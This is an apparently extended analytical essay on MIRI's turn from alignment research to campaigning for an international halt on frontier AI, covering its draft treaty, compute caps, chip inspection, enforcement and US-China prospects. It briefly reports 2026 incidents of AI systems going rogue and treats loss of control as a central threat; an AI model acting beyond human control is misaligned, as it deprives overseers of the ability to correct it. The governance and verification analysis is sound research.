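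Bourgon's remark that the situation looked "a little less bleak" is better evidence of a lower estimate than the change of strategy is, but he gave no figure and also expressed doubt that policy would save humanity. In *The Problem*, which MIRI first published at the end of 2024 and revised a year later, its research scientists still expected an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone developed smarter-than-human AI that decade.

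### Dissent inside and outside MIRI

Bourgon's update also contains a dissent by Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research. She accepted a short push on policy and communications but thought MIRI's longer-run advantage lay in research. She argued that MIRI should hire more empirical researchers and work on questions regulators would need answered, such as how to base safety standards on things people can measure. She wanted to reach government scientists, regulators and decision makers in the AI companies with technical arguments, whereas MIRI planned to reach the public with philosophical ones. She expected influencing the companies and building agreement among academics to achieve more than regulation over the next one to three years.

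Thiergart's forecast has partly held up. By late 2026 MIRI was citing calls from AI chief executives and over a thousand employees for a possible industry slowdown. But it listed these calls alongside a researcher's resignation from the AI company Anthropic and a series of incidents in which AI systems went rogue. The resignation and the incidents may have influenced the companies more than any technical argument did.

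Some readers on LessWrong thought MIRI was giving up on research too early. One estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them starting from similar assumptions. The reader pointed out that late nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they thought carried light, until Einstein dropped the notion of absolute rest. Progress of this kind can be invisible from outside and then arrive within a year. The reader wanted more people working on alignment from unrelated starting points and worried that hopelessness would put them off. Another reader thought MIRI had already demoralised many young people who might have worked on the problem. A third also found MIRI's loss of hope demoralising, but replied that people should do what they think will work and not pretend to believe in a plan so that others will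 try it.

The example from physics shows that people can solve a problem after long confusion, but not that they will solve this one within a decade, and MIRI's plan depends on that deadline. Someone who gives sudden progress a 20% chance would still want a plan for the other 80%.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had argued with MIRI about strategy since at least 2011, thought MIRI had once overestimated how quickly it could solve alignment and was probably now overconfident that the problem was very hard. He warned that if alignment seemed to advance over the next few years, people would stop believing MIRI about anything else, even if the progress was illusory, because most people couldn't tell the difference. Others who wanted a pause, as he did, might lose credibility too. He estimated about a 50% chance that failed alignment would ruin the future and about a 50% chance of ruin even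 if alignment succeeded, or about 75% in total. By ruin he meant losing most of the future's potential value, which is broader than extinction.

One participant replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. A MIRI staff member had drafted almost the same answer, and added that Yudkowsky's public appearances also rested on points that are easier for politicians to check: nobody has solved alignment, experts disagree about how to do it, and many leading researchers see a serious chance of not solving it in time. The staff member opposed shifting the emphasis to people who misuse AI, because a government that fears a rival's AI has a reason to race to build its own. They conceded that they would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time.

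Events have not yet tested Dai's warning. The incidents of 2026 made AI systems look harder to control, so MIRI hasn't had to defend its position against apparent success.

### Asking for a shutdown

Gretta Duleba, who managed communications at MIRI, published a fuller plan in May 2024. Its objective was to "Shut it Down", meaning to convince the major powers to end frontier AI development worldwide (MIRI, 2024). Duleba expected political bargaining to turn any ordinary bill into a compromise too weak to save anyone. She thought politicians would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understood that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. In the meantime, MIRI would ask for the off switch, a less dramatic measure.

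Her main audience was policymakers and their staff, followed by the advisers they trust, especially those with a background in national security. She didn't expect to convince most recognised AI experts and didn't think MIRI needed to. The general public mattered because elected politicians want to please voters. MIRI would also keep talking to very technical people, who were its strongest advocates and the best judges of whether its arguments were sound.

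Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic and save up credibility. She declined because many other groups already worked that way, and because their staff often agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. She also thought audiences were tired of political manoeuvring, and that only the whole message could justify the drastic measures MIRI wanted.

MIRI accepted the risk that this approach would lead politicians to dismiss it or stop inviting it in the short term. If Duleba was right that half-measures don't help, partly convincing a politician achieves little. One LessWrong reader of *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* denied that MIRI had a good track record, but thought the core concerns remained and saw many other ways AI could make the future dystopian.

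Duleba also named three things MIRI would not do. It would not organise protests, though some staff joined them privately. It would not build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because by the time anyone could demonstrate the worst ones it would be too late. It would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous, since he was short of time and energy and MIRI wanted other spokespeople. She planned to begin with lasting material such as a new website, a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference to accompany the book.

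### The governance team and the book

Part of MIRI's remaining research budget went to a new Technical Governance Team, which studies how a halt could work in practice, including whether anyone could monitor the computing power that frontier AI needs. The team compared four ways the world might govern AI and found an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe in all of them except a halt. It also helped write a draft treaty for a halt. The team comments on proposed government rules, and it took part in the working groups for the European Union's code of practice on AI, where it tried to get misalignment taken into account. In late 2025 Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and Aaron Scher, a researcher on the team, spoke to the scientific advisers of the UN Secretary-General. MIRI expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3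 million on research. Most of the research money was for governance, and MIRI described the alignment research it still supported as a small amount.

The short book became *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which MIRI ran as a campaign. It reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list in 2025. Its endorsers included the actress Whoopi Goldberg, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and a retired three-star general. Some reviewers called it essential and others dismissed it. It cost MIRI far more to produce and promote than it brought in, which MIRI had expected. Soares told Exame that the way out was political, and the magazine described the book as the point where he gave up on the technical route after about a decade. MIRI reported that several members of Congress said the book had affected their thinking, but that it was not yet clear whether they would act on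 it. Because these are private remarks reported by MIRI itself, they are better evidence of its access to Congress than of its influence there.

Critics doubted that MIRI was suited to the new job. In a review of the book for *Asterisk* magazine, Clara Collier wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares persistently failed to update their beliefs. In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined AI as programs people wrote by hand, and his conclusion had stayed the same even though today's systems learn from human writing. A commenter who quoted her on the Effective Altruism Forum added that people who react to criticism as badly as Yudkowsky did would make poor advocates. Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI, replied in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* that the type of system had never been important to the argument. He said that any AI powerful enough to do what people want from superintelligence would be very hard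 to make safe, and harder still if engineers grow it and don't understand it. He compared this to playing a strong chess program, whose moves nobody can predict although everyone knows it will win. Another commenter answered that "hard to make safe" is a much weaker claim than "everyone dies", and that detailed knowledge of real machines is needed to get from one to the other.

MIRI's leaders abandoned a research programme they had believed in and admitted they had misjudged the public. Those changes concerned what could be done about the danger. They have hardly changed their view of how large the danger is if somebody builds superintelligence, which was the subject of Collier's complaint.

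### The campaign in 2026

At the end of 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, without knowing whether people who had paid for its alignment research would also pay for its policy work. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that it raised $3.4 million against a target of $6 million. The 155 people who had donated before provided 62% of the individual donations, and 195 new donors provided the rest. Early in 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave another $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and MIRI's reserves roughly tripled.

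For 2026 MIRI planned to produce less new material and to help others who were raising the alarm. In March, MIRI (2026) urged its supporters to buy tickets for *The AI Doc*, a documentary in which two of its staff appeared. The film sold about 80,000 tickets in its first ten days. MIRI's staff also wrote an op-ed for *The Hill*, a Washington newspaper, asking the American government to lead in coordinating a global halt, and the governance team had six papers accepted for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), its new daily news service, AI StopWatch, covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction because MIRI hopes that readers who come for the other subjects will become more open to its view of the long-term risk.

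In November MIRI launched an advertising campaign with the agency Don't Panic, with plans for cinema showings and outdoor advertising in New York. Bourgon said the public had never agreed to the risks of superintelligence and should be able to refuse them. In the LessWrong post *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) objected that the campaign's film neither defines superintelligence nor explains why it would threaten everything people love, so it mostly persuades viewers that extinction would be bad. Another user thought it was fine, because plenty of people already distrust AI companies. MIRI had earlier planned to catch people's attention with short-lived content and then lead them to longer explanations. The campaign suits that plan only if viewers look for the explanation.

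MIRI has also moved towards the grass-roots campaigning it ruled out in 2024. Its website now asks visitors to press their representatives for "an urgent, international pause", a milder word than the halt it requests elsewhere. It also asks them to pledge to join a march in Washington, which will go ahead only if 100,000 other people pledge. MIRI tells visitors this condition ensures that their presence will count. It also avoids the fear of looking foolish that Yudkowsky described in 2017, because nobody who signs risks marching alone.

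## What kind of halt would make them less worried?

MIRI has asked at different times for a shutdown, a halt and a pause, but the policy it means has changed little since Yudkowsky described it in TIME in March 2023. MIRI's governance researchers have since turned his few paragraphs into a draft treaty, with numbers that explain why the pessimists expect a looser agreement to fail within a few years.

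### The terms of the TIME essay

Yudkowsky (2023) wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that a six-month pause would be better than none, but he did not sign the open letter calling for one because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little.

His worldwide, open-ended moratorium on large training runs would bind governments and armed forces too. The only exception he considered was for AI trained purely on problems in biology, and he would drop even that if it complicated matters. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI. They would cap the computing power allowed for training and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. They would also track every GPU sold and quickly reach agreements with other countries so that the banned work could not move abroad.

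He wrote that if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted diplomats to state openly that preventing extinction by AI ranked above preventing a full nuclear exchange. He also wrote that allied nuclear powers should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

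Yudkowsky has had to explain several times that the risk he meant in this passage was that a nuclear power might retaliate after a conventional strike on its data centre. He opposes any first use of nuclear weapons and thinks a conventional missile would be enough. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) imagined North Korea stealing chips and building an unmonitored data centre. He argued that the United States and China should tell it to shut the site down or have it destroyed with conventional weapons. He doubted that North Korea would respond with its roughly 50 nuclear bombs, but he would not spare the data centre because of that possibility.

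He wrote that essay after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In it he distinguished lawful force, which people can predict and avoid by obeying a known rule, from attacks by individuals, which he condemned and considered useless for stopping AI. He wants governments to announce the use of force in advance because wars often start when one side misreads what the other will do. One historical view is that Hitler took Britain's polite warnings over Poland in 1939 as a sign that it would not fight.

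In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter objected that this goes beyond enforcing a treaty, because Yudkowsky would also strike countries that had never signed. He accepts that this would be extraordinary. The nearest precedent he offers is Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, and a commenter added Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in Syria. Neither attack led to a wider war. But in both cases a nuclear power attacked a country without nuclear weapons, so they are weak evidence about what would follow a strike on China or Russia.

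Another commenter thought the plan made sense for somebody 99% sure of catastrophe but was "absolutely insane" for somebody below 20%. In terms of the model above, this commenter thinks enforcement would raise r, the danger that remains under a halt, so much that the halt would not be worth having. Somebody replied that China's leaders do not want to die either and might come to see the danger. MIRI's treaty depends on their doing so, since China would be one of its founders.

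Yudkowsky wrote that if governments adopted the full policy, there would be "a chance" that his partner's daughter would live, but he did not claim that it would make the world safe.

### Four possible futures

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI's governance team compared a halt with three other directions governments might take.

- In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work. Later they use them to impose a worldwide moratorium, which lasts until researchers have good grounds to think that they can resume safely. That could take decades.
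- In the US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and uses it to control AI development everywhere else. Barnett and Scher base this on proposals by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner and by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.
- In Light-Touch, companies carry on with little interference, much as they did in 2025.
- In Threat of Sabotage, rival countries hold each other back by threatening to wreck any AI project that gets too far ahead.

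They then rated each future on four dangers. Misuse means people use AI to do catastrophic harm, and bad lock-in means harmful conditions, such as a global dictatorship, become permanent.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
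| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Barnett and Scher accept only the halt. An American project would have to stay ahead of every rival, keep its models away from terrorists, avoid a war and still solve alignment quickly. They don't think the Light-Touch approach can last, because governments will step in once AI matters to their armies and economies. They also expect companies to release powerful models openly, which would help people make biological weapons, and these seem much easier to make than to defend against.

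Threat of Sabotage works only while countries can monitor and disrupt each other's AI projects. Security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing AI models but weak enough for a rival state to get in. Both may be possible while training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but Barnett and Scher warn that this could change.

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements. The halt is no better than two of its rivals on misuse, so the case for it is mostly that it lowers the risks of war and loss of control. Somebody who expects alignment to be easy would rate the National Project's risk of loss of control much lower, and would then mainly be weighing the risk of war against the loss of AI's benefits. Barnett and Scher list that loss among the halt's drawbacks, along with the difficulty of setting one up. They also call the halt an incomplete strategy, and how anyone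 would end it safely is a separate question.

Barnett and Scher argue that everyone should support building an off switch now, because even people who doubt the danger of misalignment should want humanity to be able to stop. They add that the same legal and technical tools would help against terrorism and international instability. The work would also take time. MIRI's draft treaty gives countries 120 days just to find their larger clusters of chips and bring them under supervision, and it cites an estimate of two to five years for developing chips that inspectors could monitor securely from a distance. Governments that waited until they were frightened would have to do this work while AI development continued.

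### Who would have to join

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published the full draft in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They call its numbers best guesses that negotiators would have to revise, and admit that governments do not yet have the will to sign it.

They would start with the United States and China because of how quickly other developers would catch up. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not make anyone else stop, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. So the two countries would lead a coalition that presses everyone else to join.

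The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council whose decisions must be unanimous. Each could veto the rulings of a technical body that runs inspections and sets the detailed limits. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Other countries would have a practical reason to sign, because members could normally buy AI chips from one another, while the coalition would normally refuse to sell them to outsiders. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could follow the rules without signing, as it already does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It is unclear whether Washington and Beijing would agree to any of this or keep to it.

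Members would promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows how much more progress would produce such a system, members would also promise not to do work that materially advances towards it. The coalition would treat any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove the developers' intent.

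### The limits on training

Compute is the total amount of calculation a task takes. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second. Larger models trained on more data generally need more FLOP, and have generally been more capable.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it. They use compute as a stand-in because people can measure it in advance. They set four rules:

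- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, that is, a 1 followed by 24 zeros.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers must hand over their code and give inspectors access to their data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developers may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.
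- Nobody may do more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models past the main cap. They had published many of these, so nobody could now stop people from using them.

The main cap would have ruled out some models that people were already using when the draft came out. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit. The cap is deliberately low, to leave a margin for better methods. The draft cites as a precedent the naval powers' 1922 agreement to scrap dozens of existing warships. The technical body could allow larger runs for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

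Caps on training are useless if people can train in secret, so the draft also covers chips. Anybody with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia, would have to keep them in a registered facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. They would still own the chips, though some would have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Countries would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips.

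The authors would have liked a limit lower than 16 chips, but small clusters are hard to find. They think intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect the search to be quite difficult. The limit is therefore a compromise between danger and detectability, and some clusters well above it might escape notice.

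### How long would a small cluster take?

Suppose somebody keeps exactly 16 H100s, which need no registration, and uses them to train a forbidden model. The draft gives the speed of one H100 as 990 trillion FLOP per second, so 16 of them perform 1.584 × 10^16. The time to reach the cap is then

10^24 ÷ (1.584 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 731 days

or two years. The same chips would reach 10^22 FLOP, where the inspections begin, in 7.3 days. Scher and colleagues get the same answers by assuming that the chips work with less precise numbers, which doubles their speed, but sit idle half the time. The lower cap on retraining an older model would take only 73 days, so that rule is easier to break in secret.

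A cheat could cut the two years to about three months by combining eight small clusters. The draft therefore counts chips connected for a joint task as one cluster, wherever they are, and restricts research into training across scattered sites.

Better algorithms are harder to guard against. According to research the draft relies on, the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continued during a halt, 16 chips would need less and less time to train a model as capable as the cap allows today. The last column shows how far governments would have to lower the limit on unregistered chips to keep that time at two years.

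| Years of progress | FLOP needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s | Limit that keeps it at two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | 16 chips |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months | 5 chips |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days | 2 chips |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | less than 1 chip |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days | less than a tenth of a chip |

After three years the limit would have to fall below a single chip. After a little more than four years, the training run would need less than 10^22 FLOP, and anyone could do it legally without telling an inspector unless the technical body had lowered that threshold too. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the FLOP needed about sevenfold. A jump of that size alone would reduce the two years to about 100 days.

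A model at today's cap is not a superintelligence, and the cap was chosen in the belief that models of that size are harmless with the algorithms of 2025. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take. If it took 10^27 FLOP (an invented figure), 16 chips would need 2,000 years today. After six years of threefold annual gains in efficiency, they would need less than three years. A limit on compute alone could therefore give strong protection at first and very little within ten years.

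### Limits on research

This is why the draft restricts research, although Scher and colleagues write that such bans are controversial and normally a bad idea. The restrictions cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, training methods designed to escape the limits, and more efficient AI chips or new ways to manufacture them. More efficient chips would also use less electricity, which would make a data centre easier to hide. Members would ban some of this work and allow the rest under supervision. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or designing materials, could continue if it did not make AI more capable in general.

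The ban would have to be close to complete. Suppose it slowed the yearly gain from threefold to one and a half times (again an invented figure). A run that needs 10^24 FLOP today would then fall below the inspection threshold after about 11 years instead of four. That would help, but the halt is meant to be able to last for decades, so governments would still have to keep lowering the caps.

To check on the ban, inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in organisations whose projects look close to the forbidden kind. The paper argues that this is feasible because the leading companies have only around 5,000 technical staff, and the number of people critical to frontier development is probably in the hundreds. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre set up in 1994 did for Soviet nuclear scientists. Large secret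 projects would probably attract the attention of spies, but the paper concedes that a few people working on a different approach to AI with ordinary computers might not.

### Checking the chips and punishing violations

The coalition would leave the registered chips intact so that people could keep using existing AI systems. Inspectors would need to distinguish running a finished model (inference) from training a new one. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so connecting them with slow cables would allow inference and prevent training. Inspectors could also watch the chips with tamper-proof cameras, measure their electricity use and rerun some of the declared work to check whether the results matched. If they could not tell what a facility was doing, it would have to switch off its chips.

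Here the draft is more lenient than the TIME essay, in which Yudkowsky wanted the large clusters shut down. That leniency depends on existing models being safe to run. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that those models were not obviously capable enough to advance the creation of superintelligence much, and warned that governments would need more invasive controls if that changed. By April 2026, Yudkowsky was writing that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model had found critical security holes in every operating system and browser, and that it could harm a state as badly as another state could. A cap on new training would not prevent harm from running a model that is already finished.

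If somebody broke the agreement, the coalition would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, countries could disrupt the project by other means, and having the chips in known places would make them easier to disable. The draft includes a procedure for settling disputes, to keep members from acting against each other needlessly. Countries that never signed would not be exempt, and the draft describes a single superintelligence built by one of them as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. Its language is more diplomatic than Yudkowsky's, but it too would have the coalition prepare to stop a determined violator by force.

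Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They consider the alternative worse, because without an agreement, between one and ten people could control an aligned superintelligence, which might give them unrivalled power. In response to the same worry, Yudkowsky writes that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from acquiring nuclear weapons, and that they were wrong. The comparison is good evidence that states can restrain a technology without tyranny. It is weaker evidence that a halt would work, since India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all got the bomb, and the pessimists think one failure with superintelligence would be enough to kill everyone.

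### Why weaker measures would not reassure them

The pessimists think a short pause would not be enough because they expect alignment to take a long time. Scher and colleagues accept that a stop of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last much longer, since leaders can shorten it if the problem turns out to be easy. Some people hope to shorten it by having AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt this would work because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and systems that are strong enough may already be too dangerous to trust.

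Companies' safety policies usually promise caution once their models reach some dangerous level of ability. The authors object that nobody can reliably tell in advance when that will happen, and that governments need to halt development before anyone has trained such a model. Companies also have little power to stop the race alone. Yudkowsky expects that Google would replace Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, if he tried to close it. If Google gave up AI, its researchers would go elsewhere and other companies would buy the chips. Yudkowsky is therefore not interested in which company behaves best. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* quotes him as calling OpenAI's management noticeably worse than the rest and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better, but saying the law should treat them all the same.

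Mistrust also weakens voluntary accords. Scher and colleagues considered letting countries volunteer their chips for monitoring but rejected the idea because some would refuse, and the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. The same reasoning applies to companies that sign a promise nobody can check, even if they are sincere.

A national law doesn't bind other countries. When supporters of an American proposal to ban new data centres asked Yudkowsky for his opinion, he told them that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data centre in another country. They later added a rule against exporting GPUs to countries without similar laws. He was pleased, and a little amazed, that his remark might have had an effect.

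Pacing does not help much if it only delays the same outcome. Yudkowsky contrasts AI with coal, where preventing one power station leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air. He argues that shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. That holds only if researchers would not use the extra time well. Someone who thinks a few more years could make alignment work would value pacing much more, and even a pessimist could value it as time to build the off switch.

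ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asks for something narrower than MIRI does, a prohibition on superintelligence alone. Because ordinary AI development could continue, this proposal is easier to explain and would cost companies less. By MIRI's reasoning, it is sufficient only if it also covers the steps that lead up to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues draw a comparison with the international ban on blinding lasers, which forbids using or transferring the weapons but is not written to prevent anyone from ever testing one or making one by accident. Somebody could likewise build a superintelligence without knowing that the next training run would produce one, and a law against the finished product would apply too late. The two proposals have the same aim, and how much they differ depends on how far below superintelligence the prohibition begins.

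The draft allows a gradual start, with measures to build trust and transparency before the full limits. Such measures can be useful steps, but five conditions distinguish them from the halt the draft calls for.

| Condition | What it requires | What does not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| International | The United States and China take part, and the rules reach every other country able to build superintelligence | A national ban, or a deal between two countries that ignores the rest |
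| Binding | Governments and companies must comply by law | A company's own safety policy, or a voluntary accord |
| Verified | Members can check each other's chips, training and research without relying on trust | Companies or countries reporting on themselves |
| Enforced | Violators face consequences they know in advance, including those who never signed | A treaty whose members can only protest |
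| Stops training | Nobody trains above a low cap, with no fixed end date, and the limits keep up with better algorithms | A six-month pause, pacing, or a ban that applies only to a finished superintelligence |

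## Could such a halt be agreed and kept?

The draft treaty needs two governments that distrust each other to sign it and everyone to obey it for decades. Many people doubt this can happen, including some who fear superintelligence as much as MIRI does.

### Would the United States and China sign?

In 2024 Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of Gladstone AI, published the first assessment of catastrophic AI risk commissioned by the American government. In October 2026 they published an analysis based on interviews with leading arms-control negotiators, who did not expect a treaty on AI between the United States and China if things went on as they were.

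On Liron Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates*, Jeremie Harris called a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. He and his brother expect serious negotiation only after an AI accident has killed people. Harris's example was a blackout that leaves 93 million people without power for a month and kills two million. Trump would then deal directly with Xi and have to make sure that China had really stopped, which Harris says no current technology can confirm with confidence. The brothers therefore want the United States to prepare its means of enforcement before such an accident.

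The Senate's record is more mixed than the word "non-starter" suggests. A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present. The Senate approved a partial ban on nuclear tests by 80 votes to 19 in 1963 and a ban on medium-range missiles by 93 to 5 in 1988, but it rejected a ban on all nuclear tests in 1999. Presidents can also make agreements without the Senate, but these are a poor basis for a halt meant to last decades because later presidents can easily abandon them, as Trump abandoned Barack Obama's nuclear deal with Iran in 2018.

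The 1963 ban fits the Harrises' view of what a crisis can do. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* lists the Cuban Missile Crisis among the shocks that produced it, and governments signed it less than ten months after the crisis ended. But the negotiators could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so they banned only the kinds of test that countries could detect from outside. Both superpowers went on testing underground for decades. An emergency deal on AI might similarly cover the big data centres and leave out whatever inspectors could not yet check. Even frightened governments can enforce only what they can verify, which is a further reason to share Soares's 2022 doubt that an accident would change much.

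Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the sceptics are imagining leaders who do not understand the danger. On their book's website, in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they concede that a reckless state might go ahead if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They think the real odds are far worse, and that any government that understood this would want to join a treaty and help enforce it. They point out that North Korea broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has never used them, because its leaders know that nobody wins a nuclear war.

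A simple calculation shows how much their reply requires. Suppose a leader rates a halt at 0, sole control of superintelligence at 1 and extinction at −10 (invented figures). With a 5% chance of extinction, racing is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, so the leader races. Once the chance of extinction passes about 9%, a halt is better. A leader could therefore want a halt while being far less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, provided the other side would stop too. If rivals will build superintelligence anyway, stopping alone saves nobody, however sure the leader is of disaster. Understanding the danger makes governments want a treaty, but they need a way to check on each other before they can rely on one.

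The evidence that leaders understand it this way is slight. Four people who attended the first official talks, in Geneva in 2024, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed the risk of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to American export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Seth Center, who led the American delegation, thinks some Chinese researchers now take the risks more seriously and that China's leaders discuss them more openly. But he warned in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that Beijing may also see American alarm as a chance to push its own models worldwide.

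The American side is no more promising. When Anthropic's chief executive called for a global slowdown in September 2026, Trump refused because "whoever wins AI wins", according to the Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. Trump would not have said this if he thought the winner would die too. Yudkowsky and Soares may be right about what leaders would do if they shared the pessimists' view, but North Korea's restraint is evidence only of how its leaders respond to a danger they already recognise.

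Soares also thinks an agreement needs few founding members. He told Exame that a deal between the United States and China would be enough to stop any company or other country from going ahead alone, if the two treated advanced chips like fissile material, kept in known places under international monitoring. This is plausible because so few companies make the chips. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), Bourgon said that three companies design them, one company in Taiwan manufactures 90% of them, and one Dutch company builds the machines needed to make them. He added that controlling chips will get harder over time. The two governments would also have to use their control over chips to restrain everyone else, as MIRI's draft treaty provides.

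It is hard to find a numerical forecast of an enforced international halt. The judgements people have offered mostly concern much smaller steps:

- In March 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, considered whether AI companies would promise to stop if all the others did. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026) he called this a reasonable request but "so unlikely to happen" that protests for it would mainly raise awareness.
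- In May Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI policy centre, told the Los Angeles Times there was "almost no support" among American policymakers even for formal talks with China on governing AI.
- In September Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, was not optimistic about anything beyond a statement of principles. He thought concrete steps might need "some accident or crisis".
- The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects a process of at least one to two years, and something other than a single arms-control treaty at the end of it. One reason is that Beijing has no agency with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI.

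These judgements suggest that a halt in the next year or two is unlikely, but attitudes can change fast. Sullivan said that Washington had been indifferent to such talks, but that this had "all changed in the past few weeks" after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both capitals.

### Could a country cheat?

Michaela Dodge, a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several chip companies, think a signed treaty would be worse than none. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write that countries are investing in AI because it could greatly amplify their power. In a related article, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) predict that China would sign an agreement intending to cheat. They expect American companies to mostly obey because US law backs treaties, while the Chinese Communist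 Party would make sure its own side did not. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles, which limited its armed forces after the First World War. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* raises similar doubts but recommends talks and voluntary norms, without binding commitments.

This is a strong argument against trusting a country just because it has signed a treaty, but MIRI's draft relies on inspection. Inspectors have sometimes succeeded against a determined rival. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had made one of the banned missiles and went on making a permitted one that looked much like it, so American inspectors lived beside the factory for thirteen years, checked what left it and X-rayed containers to check their contents. By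 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a new missile that violated it.

The ban on biological weapons failed much sooner. Countries began signing it in 1972, and it made no provision for inspectors. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, hiding much of it in civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

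AI chips are more like the missiles. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, estimated that about three factories make the main component of all advanced chips, so inspectors could follow everything that leaves them. Big data centres are also hard to hide, because 50,000 H100 chips draw about as much power as 50,000 average homes and companies usually advertise where they build.

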